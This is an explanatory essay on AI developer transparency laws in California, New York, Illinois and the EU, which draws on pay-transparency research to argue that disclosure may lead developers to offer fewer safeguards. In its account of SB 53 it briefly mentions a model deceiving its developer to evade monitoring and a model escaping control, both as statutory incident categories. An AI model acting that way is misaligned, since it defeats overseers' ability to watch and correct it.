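# Unintended equilibrium effects of transparency mandates on AI developers

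## AI disclosure laws and the meaning of an equilibrium effect

Transparency mandates on AI developers are laws requiring companies to publish, or report to an authority, how they test their most capable AI models and manage the risks. The European Union adopted such rules in 2024, California followed in 2025, and New York and Illinois completed theirs in 2026. The American laws leave developers largely free to build what they like, provided they disclose certain information and follow their own published plans. Whether these laws make anyone safer depends on what people do with the information and how developers behave when they know others will have it.

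Research on pay shows why the reaction to a transparency law matters. Several American states passed laws protecting workers who discuss their pay with colleagues, so that underpaid workers could find out and ask for more. Average wages fell because employers bargained harder.

Suppose a firm pays one worker $20 an hour and another $24 for the same job. The first worker learns of the gap through disclosure, asks for $24 and gets it, so the average wage rises from $22 to $24. This is the **direct effect** of disclosure, the change it causes while everyone else's strategy stays the same. But the employer now knows that a raise for one worker will soon become a raise for both, so it has a reason to refuse $24 to anybody. If both workers end up at $21, the gap has closed and the average has fallen. This is the **equilibrium effect**, the change disclosure causes once everyone has adjusted to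 it and to each other's adjustments.

An AI developer's disclosures can set off adjustments too. Suppose a company publishes test results showing that its new model gives real help with designing biological weapons, along with the measures it took in response. The direct effect is that officials and customers know more. A rival also learns from the results, and might copy the protective measures or conclude that it has fallen behind and hurry to catch up. If the first company expects either reaction, it might test differently or disclose less. The pay research does not show which of these will happen, since AI companies are not bargaining over wages. Equilibrium effects can also be beneficial. If customers begin to choose models by their published protections, rivals may improve theirs without any official asking them to.

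### Evaluations, safeguards and the documents that describe them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold for which developers it covers. Before releasing a model, these companies run capability evaluations to test what it can do, including dangerous things. An evaluator might ask the model to solve laboratory problems that someone making a biological weapon would face, or to break into a simulated company network.

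A worrying result does not by itself rule out release, because the company can add safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, securing its files against theft, or delaying its release.

Outsiders learn about a developer's safety testing and safeguards mainly from two documents. A safety framework is a developer's general statement of which risks it tests for and which safeguards it will apply. A system card reports the tests and safeguards for one model. Developers published both before any law required them to. The American statutes use the names "frontier AI framework" and "transparency report", and a system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

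### What the four laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026, and the other two states based their laws on it. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, decides on safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models from theft. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

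The developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

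"Deploying" means making a model available to third parties, so using a model inside the company that built it does not trigger the public report. Instead, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts even if no one is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic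 risk.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amended text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S. 8828, closely follows California's law and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

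Some differences between the New York and California laws could matter a good deal. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" it. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any departure from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries. The office may also add reporting and publication duties by regulation, so the list of disclosures can grow without a new statute.

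The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, adds an annual independent audit of large developers. The auditor sees unredacted documents and judges whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer pays the auditor's fee. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified firms, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have carried out a formal audit.

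The Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later. The duty to publish a transparency report has no separate start date, so it appears to begin with the act. In 2027, large developers would therefore have to summarize in these reports assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require them to have. This should matter little in practice, since California and New York will already require a framework.

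The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes duties of conduct as well as disclosure on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes this status for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Providers that do not sign it must show compliance by other means. Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and most of this material goes only to the regulator.

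| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who** | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Same thresholds | Same thresholds | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumption above 10²⁵ operations); no revenue test |
| **To the public** | Framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of framework and model reports where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
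| **To an authority** | Incidents; summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus ownership statement | Same, plus ownership statement and redacted audit report | Notice that a model qualifies; technical documentation on request; serious incidents; under the Code, framework and model reports |
| **When** | Model report by release; incidents in 15 days; internal-use summaries normally every three months | Same, but incidents in 72 hours | Same as New York; audit yearly | Notice in two weeks; under the Code, model report normally by release and first incident report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
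| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | Duties August 2, 2025; Commission fines August 2, 2026 |
| **Redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Same | Same | Under the Code, commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken safeguards; officials must protect confidential material |
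| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue, while a first violation in any of the three states costs at most $1 million. The state laws still give developers' frameworks some force, because a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework breaks the law, even if the statute would never have required the safeguard in question. How precisely to word a previously voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal decision.

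Rivals see only part of what developers disclose. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, and the agencies will publish only anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Anyone who redacts a public document must explain the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

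### Federal pre-emption and the position in December 2026

Of the three state laws, only California's is in force as of early December 2026, and no federal statute overrides any of them. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state regulation by other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes. An executive order of December 11, 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it withheld some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules can implicitly displace conflicting state laws. These efforts did not stop the New York and Illinois laws, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* credits the order with narrowing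 or rolling back legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas.

Congress could still replace the state rules. A bipartisan draft in June would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, came before the House in July. Its requirements include model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These requirements make it largely a national version of the Illinois act.

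The bill would also bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed changing this to "floor preemption", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would then have to decide which laws are stricter. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and the preemption clause may well change again. Some form of disclosure requirement looks likely to last either way, because the main federal proposal and the state laws overlap on most of what developers should reveal.

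### The case that legislators made

The California Legislature gave its reasons at the start of SB 53. It said the major developers already published frameworks, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail, so the state wanted reporting that was "mandatory, standardized, and objective". Prompt incident reports would let officials respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. It also said greater transparency could "advance accountability, competition, and public trust".

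New York's legislature copied most of these findings almost word for word, but dropped one phrase, California's suggestion that policymakers "can align incentives" by building a transparent body of evidence. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, the Illinois bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, spoke of safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". At the signing, Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to act and warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability, the Daily Herald reported.

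The fullest version of the argument comes from the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, written by an expert group whose principles SB 53 cites with approval. The report called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning. If governments regulate before they have enough evidence, they may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure lets governments gather evidence in the meantime. The state trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and it gives public bodies the means to check their claims.

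This argument is mostly about direct effects. Officials know little and companies know a lot, so the law makes companies share what they know so that officials can make better policy later. The argument is good as far as it goes, and it could hold even if no developer changed its behavior. It is weaker if developers respond by producing less evidence, or less informative evidence. The findings barely address that possibility. They list competition as a benefit without explaining what developers would compete over, and a company that reads its rival's report could compete on the safeguards described there or on the capabilities. The redaction rules show that legislators expected rivals and attackers to read the reports, but those rules protect secrets and don't govern how rivals use the information that remains.

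### Who can react to a disclosure

Rivals can read every public framework and transparency report and compare a competitor's tests, results and safeguards with their own. Customers can use the same documents to choose a supplier, particularly businesses that would be held responsible for a model's failures. Investors may look in them for signs of legal trouble, which can lower a company's value, or of a technical lead, which can raise it.

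Employees can compare the published framework with what the company actually does. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities. New York's amended act has no such section.

Courts get involved when a state attorney general sues a developer over a missing report, a false statement or a failure to follow its framework. New York and Illinois expressly give private parties no right to sue under their acts. But all three laws leave other legal duties in place, so a plaintiff in an ordinary injury case might still try to use a published risk assessment as evidence of what the developer knew.

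Governments can react by investigating, sharing reports with one another, and changing the rules. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's law every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend whether to change which models and developers the law covers.

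## How pay transparency laws changed wage bargaining

Economists have modeled the equilibrium effect of pay transparency and measured outcomes under laws already in force. The best-known work is by Zoë Cullen of Harvard Business School and Bobak Pakzad-Hurson of Brown University. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency* (2023) observed that public debate had concentrated on the direct effect of transparency, and asked how employers respond.

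**Horizontal transparency** is the disclosure of pay between peers in one firm. **Vertical transparency** is disclosure between ranks in one firm, so that a clerk learns what a manager earns. **Cross-firm transparency** is disclosure between firms, for example through salaries in job advertisements. The three have had different effects on wages and effort, and the finding that transparency lowers wages is about horizontal transparency.

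### A firm with a hidden maximum wage

The model has one firm and many equally productive workers, each worth *v* to the firm. Only the firm knows *v*. Each worker also has an outside option, θ, which is what she would get if she did not take the job, and only she knows it. Both *v* and θ lie between 0 and 1.

1. The firm chooses the highest wage it will pay for the job, *M*, and keeps it hidden.
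2. Each worker names a wage. If she asks for more than *M*, the firm turns her away for good and she falls back on her outside option. Otherwise it hires her.
3. With probability *k*, the firm pays a new worker *M*. Otherwise she gets what she asked for.
4. With probability τ, a worker then sees what her colleagues earn. The highest wage among them tells her what *M* is.
5. With probability ρ, a worker who has seen her colleagues' pay gets a chance to renegotiate. She asks for *M* and gets it, because the firm would rather pay *M* than lose her.

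Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson treat *k* as the firm's nominal bargaining weight because a higher *k* ties pay more closely to *M*, the firm's own figure, even though it also makes a worker more likely to get more than she asked for. If *k* is 1, a worker's request doesn't affect her pay, so the firm is in effect posting a take-it-or-leave-it wage, and it will post a low one. If *k* is 0, each worker names her own wage and the firm can only accept or refuse.

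Transparency gives workers a second route to *M*. The total probability that a hired worker ends up with the firm's figure is the firm's de facto bargaining weight:

Ω = *k* + (1 − *k*)τρ

If *k* is 0.2, Ω is also 0.2 when there is no transparency. Suppose a law then gives workers a 50 percent chance of seeing their colleagues' pay, and half of those who see it can renegotiate. Ω rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, so the firm's effective bargaining weight doubles even though the rules about who makes offers to whom stay the same.

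### Why the firm refuses and the workers ask for less

Consider a firm that is thinking of raising *M* slightly. It would gain the few workers whose requests fell just above the old maximum, and each would bring a profit of *v* − *M*. It would also have to pay more to a share Ω of everybody else it hires. The firm stops raising *M* when the gain equals the cost:

(*v* − *M*) × *g*(*M*) = Ω × *G*(*M*)

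Here *G*(*M*) is the share of workers who ask for *M* or less, and *g*(*M*) measures how many ask for almost exactly *M*. If Ω is zero, the cost disappears and the firm accepts any request up to *v*, the worker's full value. If Ω is positive, the firm turns away some workers it could have hired at a profit, because it would then have to pay everyone the same high wages. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson call this the **demand effect**, since it reduces the firm's demand for expensive labor.

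The workers adjust too. A worker who raises her opening request, *a*, always runs a greater risk of losing the job. She benefits from the higher figure only if she is going to be stuck with it, which happens with probability 1 − Ω. Her best request satisfies

(*a* − θ) × *f*(*a*) = (1 − Ω) × (1 − *F*(*a*))

where *F*(*a*) is the chance that the firm's maximum is below *a*, and *f*(*a*) measures how likely it is to be almost exactly *a*. As Ω rises, bold requests bring less reward for the same risk. At Ω = 1 the worker asks for exactly her outside option, gets the job if the firm's maximum is at least that high, and relies on her colleagues' pay to tell her what to demand next. This is the **supply effect**.

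Only the demand effect depends on the employer lowering the maximum wage it will accept. Even if a firm kept its old maximum, workers who expected to learn more about coworkers' pay later would still ask for less at first, and those who never got a chance to renegotiate would remain on the lower wage.

### A worked example

Suppose *v* and θ are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The two conditions then have a simple solution. For a firm that hires anyone,

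*M* = [*v* + Ω(1 − Ω)/2] / (1 + Ω)

*a* = θ/(2 − Ω) + (1 − Ω)/2

average wage of those hired = *v*/2 + (1 − Ω)/4

The last line shows that the average wage falls steadily as the firm's effective weight rises. In an example where labor is worth 0.8 to the firm, setting *k* = 0 and ρ = 1 means that workers name their own wage and can always renegotiate once they see their colleagues' pay. Ω then equals τ.

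| | No transparency (τ = 0) | Half the workers see peers' pay (τ = 0.5) | All see it (τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's maximum wage | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Opening request of a worker whose outside option is 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Average wage if nobody had adjusted | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| Average wage after everyone has adjusted | 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.40 |
| Share of workers the firm hires | 60% | 55% | 40% |
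| Firm's profit per applicant | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The third row shows the direct effect. If half the workers suddenly saw their colleagues' pay and nobody changed strategy, those workers' pay would rise to 0.80 and the average would rise to 0.725. The fourth row shows the equilibrium effect: when strategies adjust, the average falls.

At full transparency, the firm would refuse a worker who insisted on 0.5, even though she is worth 0.8, because a lower maximum wage is slightly more profitable. With a maximum of 0.5, it would hire half the workers at a profit of 0.3 each, or 0.15 per applicant. With a maximum of 0.4, it would hire fewer workers but make 0.16 per applicant.

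Full transparency makes pay at this firm more equal by lowering every worker's wage. Workers earn between 0.50 and 0.80 under secrecy, depending on their outside options, and they all earn 0.40 under full transparency. Even the lowest-paid worker loses a fifth of her wage.

The model makes a clear prediction about wages but not about employment. Employment falls in the table, but it can rise for other firms. A firm that values labor at only 0.5 hires nobody under secrecy, because no worker asks for less than 0.5. Once workers expect to see their colleagues' pay, they make lower initial requests, and the firm can hire a quarter of them. Averaged over all possible values of *v*, the share of workers hired is 25 percent at τ = 0, about 28 percent at τ = 0.5 and 25 percent at τ = 1.

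The effect of transparency depends heavily on the starting value of *k*. If *k* were 0.8, this firm would already be close to posting its wage, and full transparency would lower the average only from 0.45 to 0.40. The model's second testable prediction is therefore that transparency should have little effect where individual workers had little bargaining power to lose.

### How much the result depends on the setup

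This model is simple, and real laws and workplaces differ from it. Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's *Supplement to "Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency"* (2023) works through several variations, and the most useful one covers laws that never reveal any individual's wage. Many countries require employers to publish only averages, or the gap between men's and women's pay. Withholding individual wages makes no difference in the model, because a higher maximum wage always goes with a higher average, so a worker who sees the average can work out the maximum and demand it.

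If men's outside options are better than women's in a particular statistical sense, the pay gap widens as the most the employer would pay rises, so publishing the gap also reveals that maximum. Real workers are unlikely to do this calculation exactly. Still, the result suggests that the equilibrium effect of aggregated disclosure may not be weak. The effect depends on whether people can infer from the published figure the best terms the other side would accept.

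Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson also considered a firm with two grades of worker, where each worker knows her own productivity but not whether she is in the better grade. A worker who sees two pay levels has to guess which one she can safely ask for. Transparency narrows the pay gap but doesn't close it, and the firm may even pay its less productive workers more than they are worth so that its better workers will settle for the lower wage.

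Workers are also worse off on average under full transparency than under secrecy, and firms better off, in a version of the model with multiple employers. Workers in this version visit firms one at a time, moving on if they are rejected, and full transparency shows them pay only at the firm they have reached. Competition between employers therefore does not by itself reverse the result, at least if workers cannot see a firm's pay before they approach it.

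Transparency affects pay differently when workers have a union. In the supplement's version, a union divides a fixed budget per worker, and individuals cannot influence the total. Transparency may then change how pay is divided among workers, but average pay stays the same.

### Why firms keep pay secret without a law

If transparency nearly doubles the firm's profit, as the table shows, why would the firm need a law to make it transparent? The same puzzle arises in real labor markets. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency in a Simple Labor Market* (2019), an earlier version of Pakzad-Hurson and Cullen's research, studied online markets for temporary, low-skill jobs that differed in pay transparency. Pay was lower and more equal under transparency, and in a field experiment transparency raised employers' profits by 27 percent. Yet many American employers forbade staff to discuss their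 pay.

A possible answer from the model is that the firm cannot make a believable promise. Suppose the firm in the example announces full transparency, and workers respond by asking only for their outside options, since they expect to renegotiate soon. The firm would then do best to hide everyone's pay. It could accept every request up to 0.8, hire 80 percent of the workers at an average wage of 0.40, and make 0.32 per applicant, twice what it would make by keeping pay transparent. An announcement alone will not persuade workers who foresee this to lower their requests, and without lower requests the firm gets the results in the first column of the table.

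A pay transparency law with real penalties removes the employer's temptation to grant secret raises. It also makes refusals credible, because a manager can truthfully say that raising one person's pay would mean raising the whole department's. The employer therefore gains from a restriction it could not have credibly imposed on itself. This explanation is weaker for firms that can irrevocably publish their pay scales, as some do. It also leaves out the possibility that transparency makes workers unhappy and less productive, for which there is good evidence.

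### Wages in thirteen American states

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested the model using "right of workers to talk" laws, which thirteen states introduced for private-sector workers between 2004 and 2016. The laws punish employers who try to silence or intimidate workers, but they do not make salaries public. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, the two economists' plain-language account in Microeconomic Insights, cites surveys in which fewer workers reported a ban on sharing salaries once the laws were in place.

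The study compared wage changes around each law with changes over the same years in states that had not passed one. Full-time private-sector wages were 2.2 percent lower after one year and 2.7 percent lower by the third, or $1,350 on a $50,000 salary. Employment rose by about 0.5 percent, which is consistent with a model in which employment can rise or fall.

This effect is modest, so Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson checked it by running the analysis in several other ways, such as including the laws passed too late to allow three years of follow-up, or holding the mix of workers by sex and education fixed. The third-year fall ranged from 2.4 to 2.9 percent. They also randomly reassigned the dates of the laws among states 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would produce so large an estimate. In nearly every version of the analysis, it did so less than 5 percent of the time.

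The exception was the comparison of states only with others in the same region, where chance could produce such a result more than 10 percent of the time. This deserves some weight because neighboring states tend to share booms and slumps, and only the regional comparison rules those out. The estimate barely changed, at 2.4 percent by the third year, but it was less precise. Another method, designed for laws that start at different times, gave more precise estimates but also found small differences between the groups of states two and three years before the laws began, when ideally there would have been none.

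The pattern across workers loosely fits the model. Graduates and non-union workers are the most likely to bargain for themselves. Wages fell 3.1 percent for people with a four-year degree, 1.3 percent for those with some college and 0.9 percent for those with no college. After three years, they fell 3.6 percent in the least unionized quarter of occupations and 1.8 percent in the most unionized quarter. However, the education estimates are too imprecise to tell apart statistically, and union contracts covered only about a fifth of workers even in the most unionized quarter.

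Government employees provide a rough check. Many had public salaries before the laws protecting discussion of pay passed, so they should have learned little from them. Their wages fell by an estimated 1.1 percent, with a plausible range from a 3.0 percent fall to a 0.9 percent rise. This range is compatible with no effect, but also with the same effect as in the private sector.

In the study, women's wages fell by 1.6 percent on average and men's by 2.0 percent, but the narrowing of the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. The study could not measure pay differences within firms because its data did not match workers to employers. The claim that these laws made pay more equal within each workplace therefore rests on the model and on other research.

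### Nine studies in five countries

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson also gathered every study they could find, up to May 2021, that measured how a real pay transparency policy affected both men's and women's wages. They found nine studies in eight papers, covering six policies. Four of the studies looked at the disclosure of individual salaries, and the other five looked at reports on the pay gap between men and women.

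| Setting | What employers disclosed | Workers under a union contract | Change in average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, non-union workplaces | Individual pay | 0% | −2.4% |
| California, city employees | Individual pay | 17% | −1.4% |
| United States, academics | Individual pay | 25% | −0.9% |
| United Kingdom, two studies | Gender pay gap | 30% | −0.8% and −1.7% |
| Denmark | Gender pay gap | 67% | −1.0% |
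| Austria, two studies | Gender pay gap | 99% | 0.0% and +0.2% |
| Canada, unionized workplaces | Individual pay | 100% | −0.1% |

Wages fell most where workers bargained individually and hardly changed where unions bargained for them. The Canadian rows are the most persuasive part of the table because they come from the same paper, cover the same kind of policy, and show almost no wage effect in unionized workplaces.

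The other rows are harder to interpret because the places they cover, such as Austria and California, differ in many ways besides unionization. Both Austrian studies examined one law and both British studies examined another, so the table contains less independent evidence than it seems to. A later paper merged the British analyses and found a fall of only 0.2 percent, as Microeconomic Insights acknowledges in a footnote. That would put Britain, where union contracts cover 30 percent of workers, closer to Austria than to California. The broad pattern survives, but it looks more like a difference between the two extremes than a steady trend.

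### What pay comparisons do to effort

The Danish law had a drawback that Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's model leaves out. Since 2006 it has required certain firms to provide wage statistics by gender. *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues, 2022) compared firms the law covered with similar firms it did not cover. The gender pay gap shrank by 2 percentage points, or 13 percent of its earlier size, mainly because men's wages grew more slowly.

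Average wages in the affected firms fell by 2.8 percent relative to the comparison group, and productivity fell by 2.7 percent. (The table's smaller figure for Denmark combines the same study's separate estimates for men and women.) Profits did not measurably change, because the firms lost about as much in output as they saved on wages. In the bargaining model the employer gains from transparency, but these Danish employers do not seem to have gained.

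Output may fall because, as experiments suggest, people work less willingly when they learn that a peer earns more. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), Card, Mas and colleagues told a random selection of University of California employees about a website listing the pay of every state worker. Those who earned less than the median for their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to say they would look for another job. Those above the median did not become noticeably happier, so the information did harm on balance.

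In *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* (2018), Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani measured how unequal pay affects attendance and output. They employed Indian manufacturing workers in small teams for a month. In some teams everyone earned the same daily wage, while in others pay depended on each worker's earlier productivity. This let the researchers compare workers who earned the same wage in equal-pay and unequal-pay teams. Unequal pay cut attendance by 18 percentage points and substantially reduced output. It had no detectable effect where workers could easily see that their better-paid teammates produced more.

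Given that last result, employers can avoid resentment by explaining pay differences or by abolishing them, and abolishing them is often easier than measuring each person's contribution. Wages may therefore fall after a transparency law because employers hold down the pay of their best-paid staff, even if nobody's bargaining position has changed. A fall in wages alone doesn't show whether bargaining or morale caused it. The union pattern supports the bargaining explanation, since union members can resent a colleague's pay as much as anyone, while the Danish fall in productivity supports the morale explanation. Both probably contribute, but no study has established how much each does.

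### Seeing the boss's pay

Pay differences do not always discourage people. Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia tested this in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?* (2022), an experiment with 2,060 employees of a large corporation. They asked employees to guess what their managers and peers earned, and many guessed badly. They then gave accurate information to some of the employees, chosen at random.

Employees who learned that their managers earned 10 percent more than they had thought worked about 1.5 percent longer hours. Those who learned the same about their peers worked about 9 percent fewer hours. Employees can see a manager's salary as one they may eventually earn, but they take a colleague's higher salary for the same job as an insult.

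*Is Pay Transparency Good?* (Cullen, 2024), a review of the field, concluded that vertical transparency can give workers more accurate and more optimistic beliefs about what they might earn, which increases motivation and productivity. Vertical transparency also gives workers less to bargain with. A clerk who finds out that her manager earns twice as much learns little about the most the firm would pay a clerk, so she cannot use the discovery to argue for higher pay.

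### Seeing what other employers pay

Laws that require employers to list salaries in job advertisements have raised wages. Slovakia's requirement, an early one, increased wages by about 3 percent. Colorado's rule took effect in 2021, and early research found that advertised wages rose by about 3 percent. About a dozen other American states had adopted similar requirements by January 2026, and European Union rules were due later that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *How Colorado's Salary Laws Sparked a Global Push for Open Pay* (2026).

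*The Impact of Pay Transparency in Job Postings on the Labor Market* (Arnold, Quach and Taska, 2025) provided a broader test by comparing states before and after these laws took effect. The share of advertisements with salary information rose by 30 percentage points, and wages rose by 1.3 to 3.6 percent across three datasets. The paper found no change in employment, the number of jobs advertised, or the skills and education employers asked for.

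Two further details suggest that competition between employers caused the increase. Arnold and colleagues report that wages also rose for workers who already had jobs, and at firms that had always advertised their pay. Those firms disclosed nothing new, but they could now see their rivals' pay. The spread of pay also did not narrow, as it should have if the law had worked mainly by letting colleagues compare their pay.

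In the model where workers visited several firms and transparency still hurt them, a worker saw a firm's pay only after reaching it and could not go back to an earlier firm. An advertisement, by contrast, shows her the pay while she can still choose. A firm that refuses her request may lose her to a competitor whose offer she has already read, so refusing is riskier. According to Microeconomic Insights, workers who can already see pay across firms also learn less from one colleague's raise, so the raise is less likely to set off a round of renegotiation.

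Salary ranges in job advertisements also create some horizontal transparency, because current employees can compare their own pay with what their firm offers new hires. The Minneapolis Fed's *Pay transparency in job postings* warns that morale may suffer if existing staff feel unfairly treated compared with new hires, but adds that comparisons do the most damage when workers see colleagues' pay directly. The measured increase in wages is therefore a net figure, which probably includes some of the downward pressure from Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson's model, outweighed by the upward pressure from competition.

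The estimates of 1.3 to 3.6 percent may not hold under other conditions. The American laws took effect from 2021 onward, when many employers were short of staff and had reason to outbid each other, so the same rule might have a smaller effect in a slump. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the New York Fed, has also documented incomplete compliance, so the estimates reflect the laws as employers followed them. Employers can read the advertisements too, and some may use them as a benchmark to avoid paying more than the going rate.

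### Who sees the information and who can use it

Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson warn against concluding that pay information is bad for workers. Their mechanism requires that one party deals separately with many others, that the others can see a concession to one of them and use it to make their own demands, and that the party making the concession would rather refuse the first request than grant them all. Under a union contract, workers who see a colleague's raise cannot demand one individually, and the effect mostly disappears. When job seekers can see rival offers, refusing becomes costly and wages go up.

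The same pay information can therefore have opposite effects depending on who learns it. If an employee earns $24 an hour, a coworker who finds out may strain the employer's budget by asking for the same wage, a trainee may aspire to earn it, and a nearby firm may compete with it. Asking only whether a law increases transparency misses most of these differences.

For AI developers, the closest parallel to a worker who learns a coworker's pay would be a regulator or customer who reads that the company granted someone else a costly safeguard and can insist on the same. A rival developer that reads the same disclosure is more like a competing employer.

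## When rivals and regulators can see a developer's safeguards

An employer may refuse one worker a raise because other workers will hear of it. Similarly, an AI developer could refuse a government, customer or staff member who asks for a costly safeguard, because others who want safeguards will hear of it.

Suppose a government asks a developer to let outside biologists test a new model for a month before release. The delay would cost the developer $2 million, and the government's goodwill is worth $5 million, so the developer would agree if the agreement stayed private. But California requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the role of outside evaluators. Other governments and big customers will read about the month of testing, and they may insist on it for the next model. Because of this **precedent effect**, in which people can demand a safeguard for every later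 model once a developer has agreed to it and published it, the developer has a reason to refuse the first request or promise less.

Its gain from agreeing is

*b* − *c* − *p* × *n* × *r*

where *b* is what the developer gets for granting the request, *c* is the cost this time, *n* is the number of later models, *p* is the chance that it will have to repeat the safeguard for each of them, and *r* is the cost of each repeat. With four later models, an even chance of repeating the tests each time and the same $2 million cost, the gain in millions of dollars is 5 − 2 − 0.5 × 4 × 2 = −1. The developer refuses a request that it would have granted in secret. The figures are only an illustration, but *p* does roughly the same work here as Ω does in the pay model, since both measure how far a concession spreads.

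Much depends on *r*. Outside testing takes a month every time. A classifier, a program that screens questions and answers for dangerous content, is expensive to build but may be fairly cheap to adapt to the next model. If each repeat costs $0.5 million, the gain is 5 − 2 − 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the developer agrees. In its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI anticipates reusing many safeguards, so most releases may need few new ones. The precedent effect should matter most for safeguards that take as much time or money the tenth time as the first, such as delays and outside tests.

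A developer can also apply a safeguard to its current model without promising it for later ones. The current model is just as safe, but outsiders have fewer commitments to hold the company to. Weaker published promises therefore don't prove that a developer's safeguards are weaker.

### Which parts of the pay model fit

Some conditions of the pay model hold well for AI developers. Only the developer knows how much money a safeguard takes, how long it delays a release and how many customers it loses, just as only the employer knows the most it would pay a worker. Each new AI model again brings similar requests from several governments and many customers. The law also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, which gives its promises some force.

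METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that signatories of the EU's code commit to adopting a "state-of-the-art" framework. Once one developer publishes a better safeguard, regulators can therefore ask the others why they lack it.

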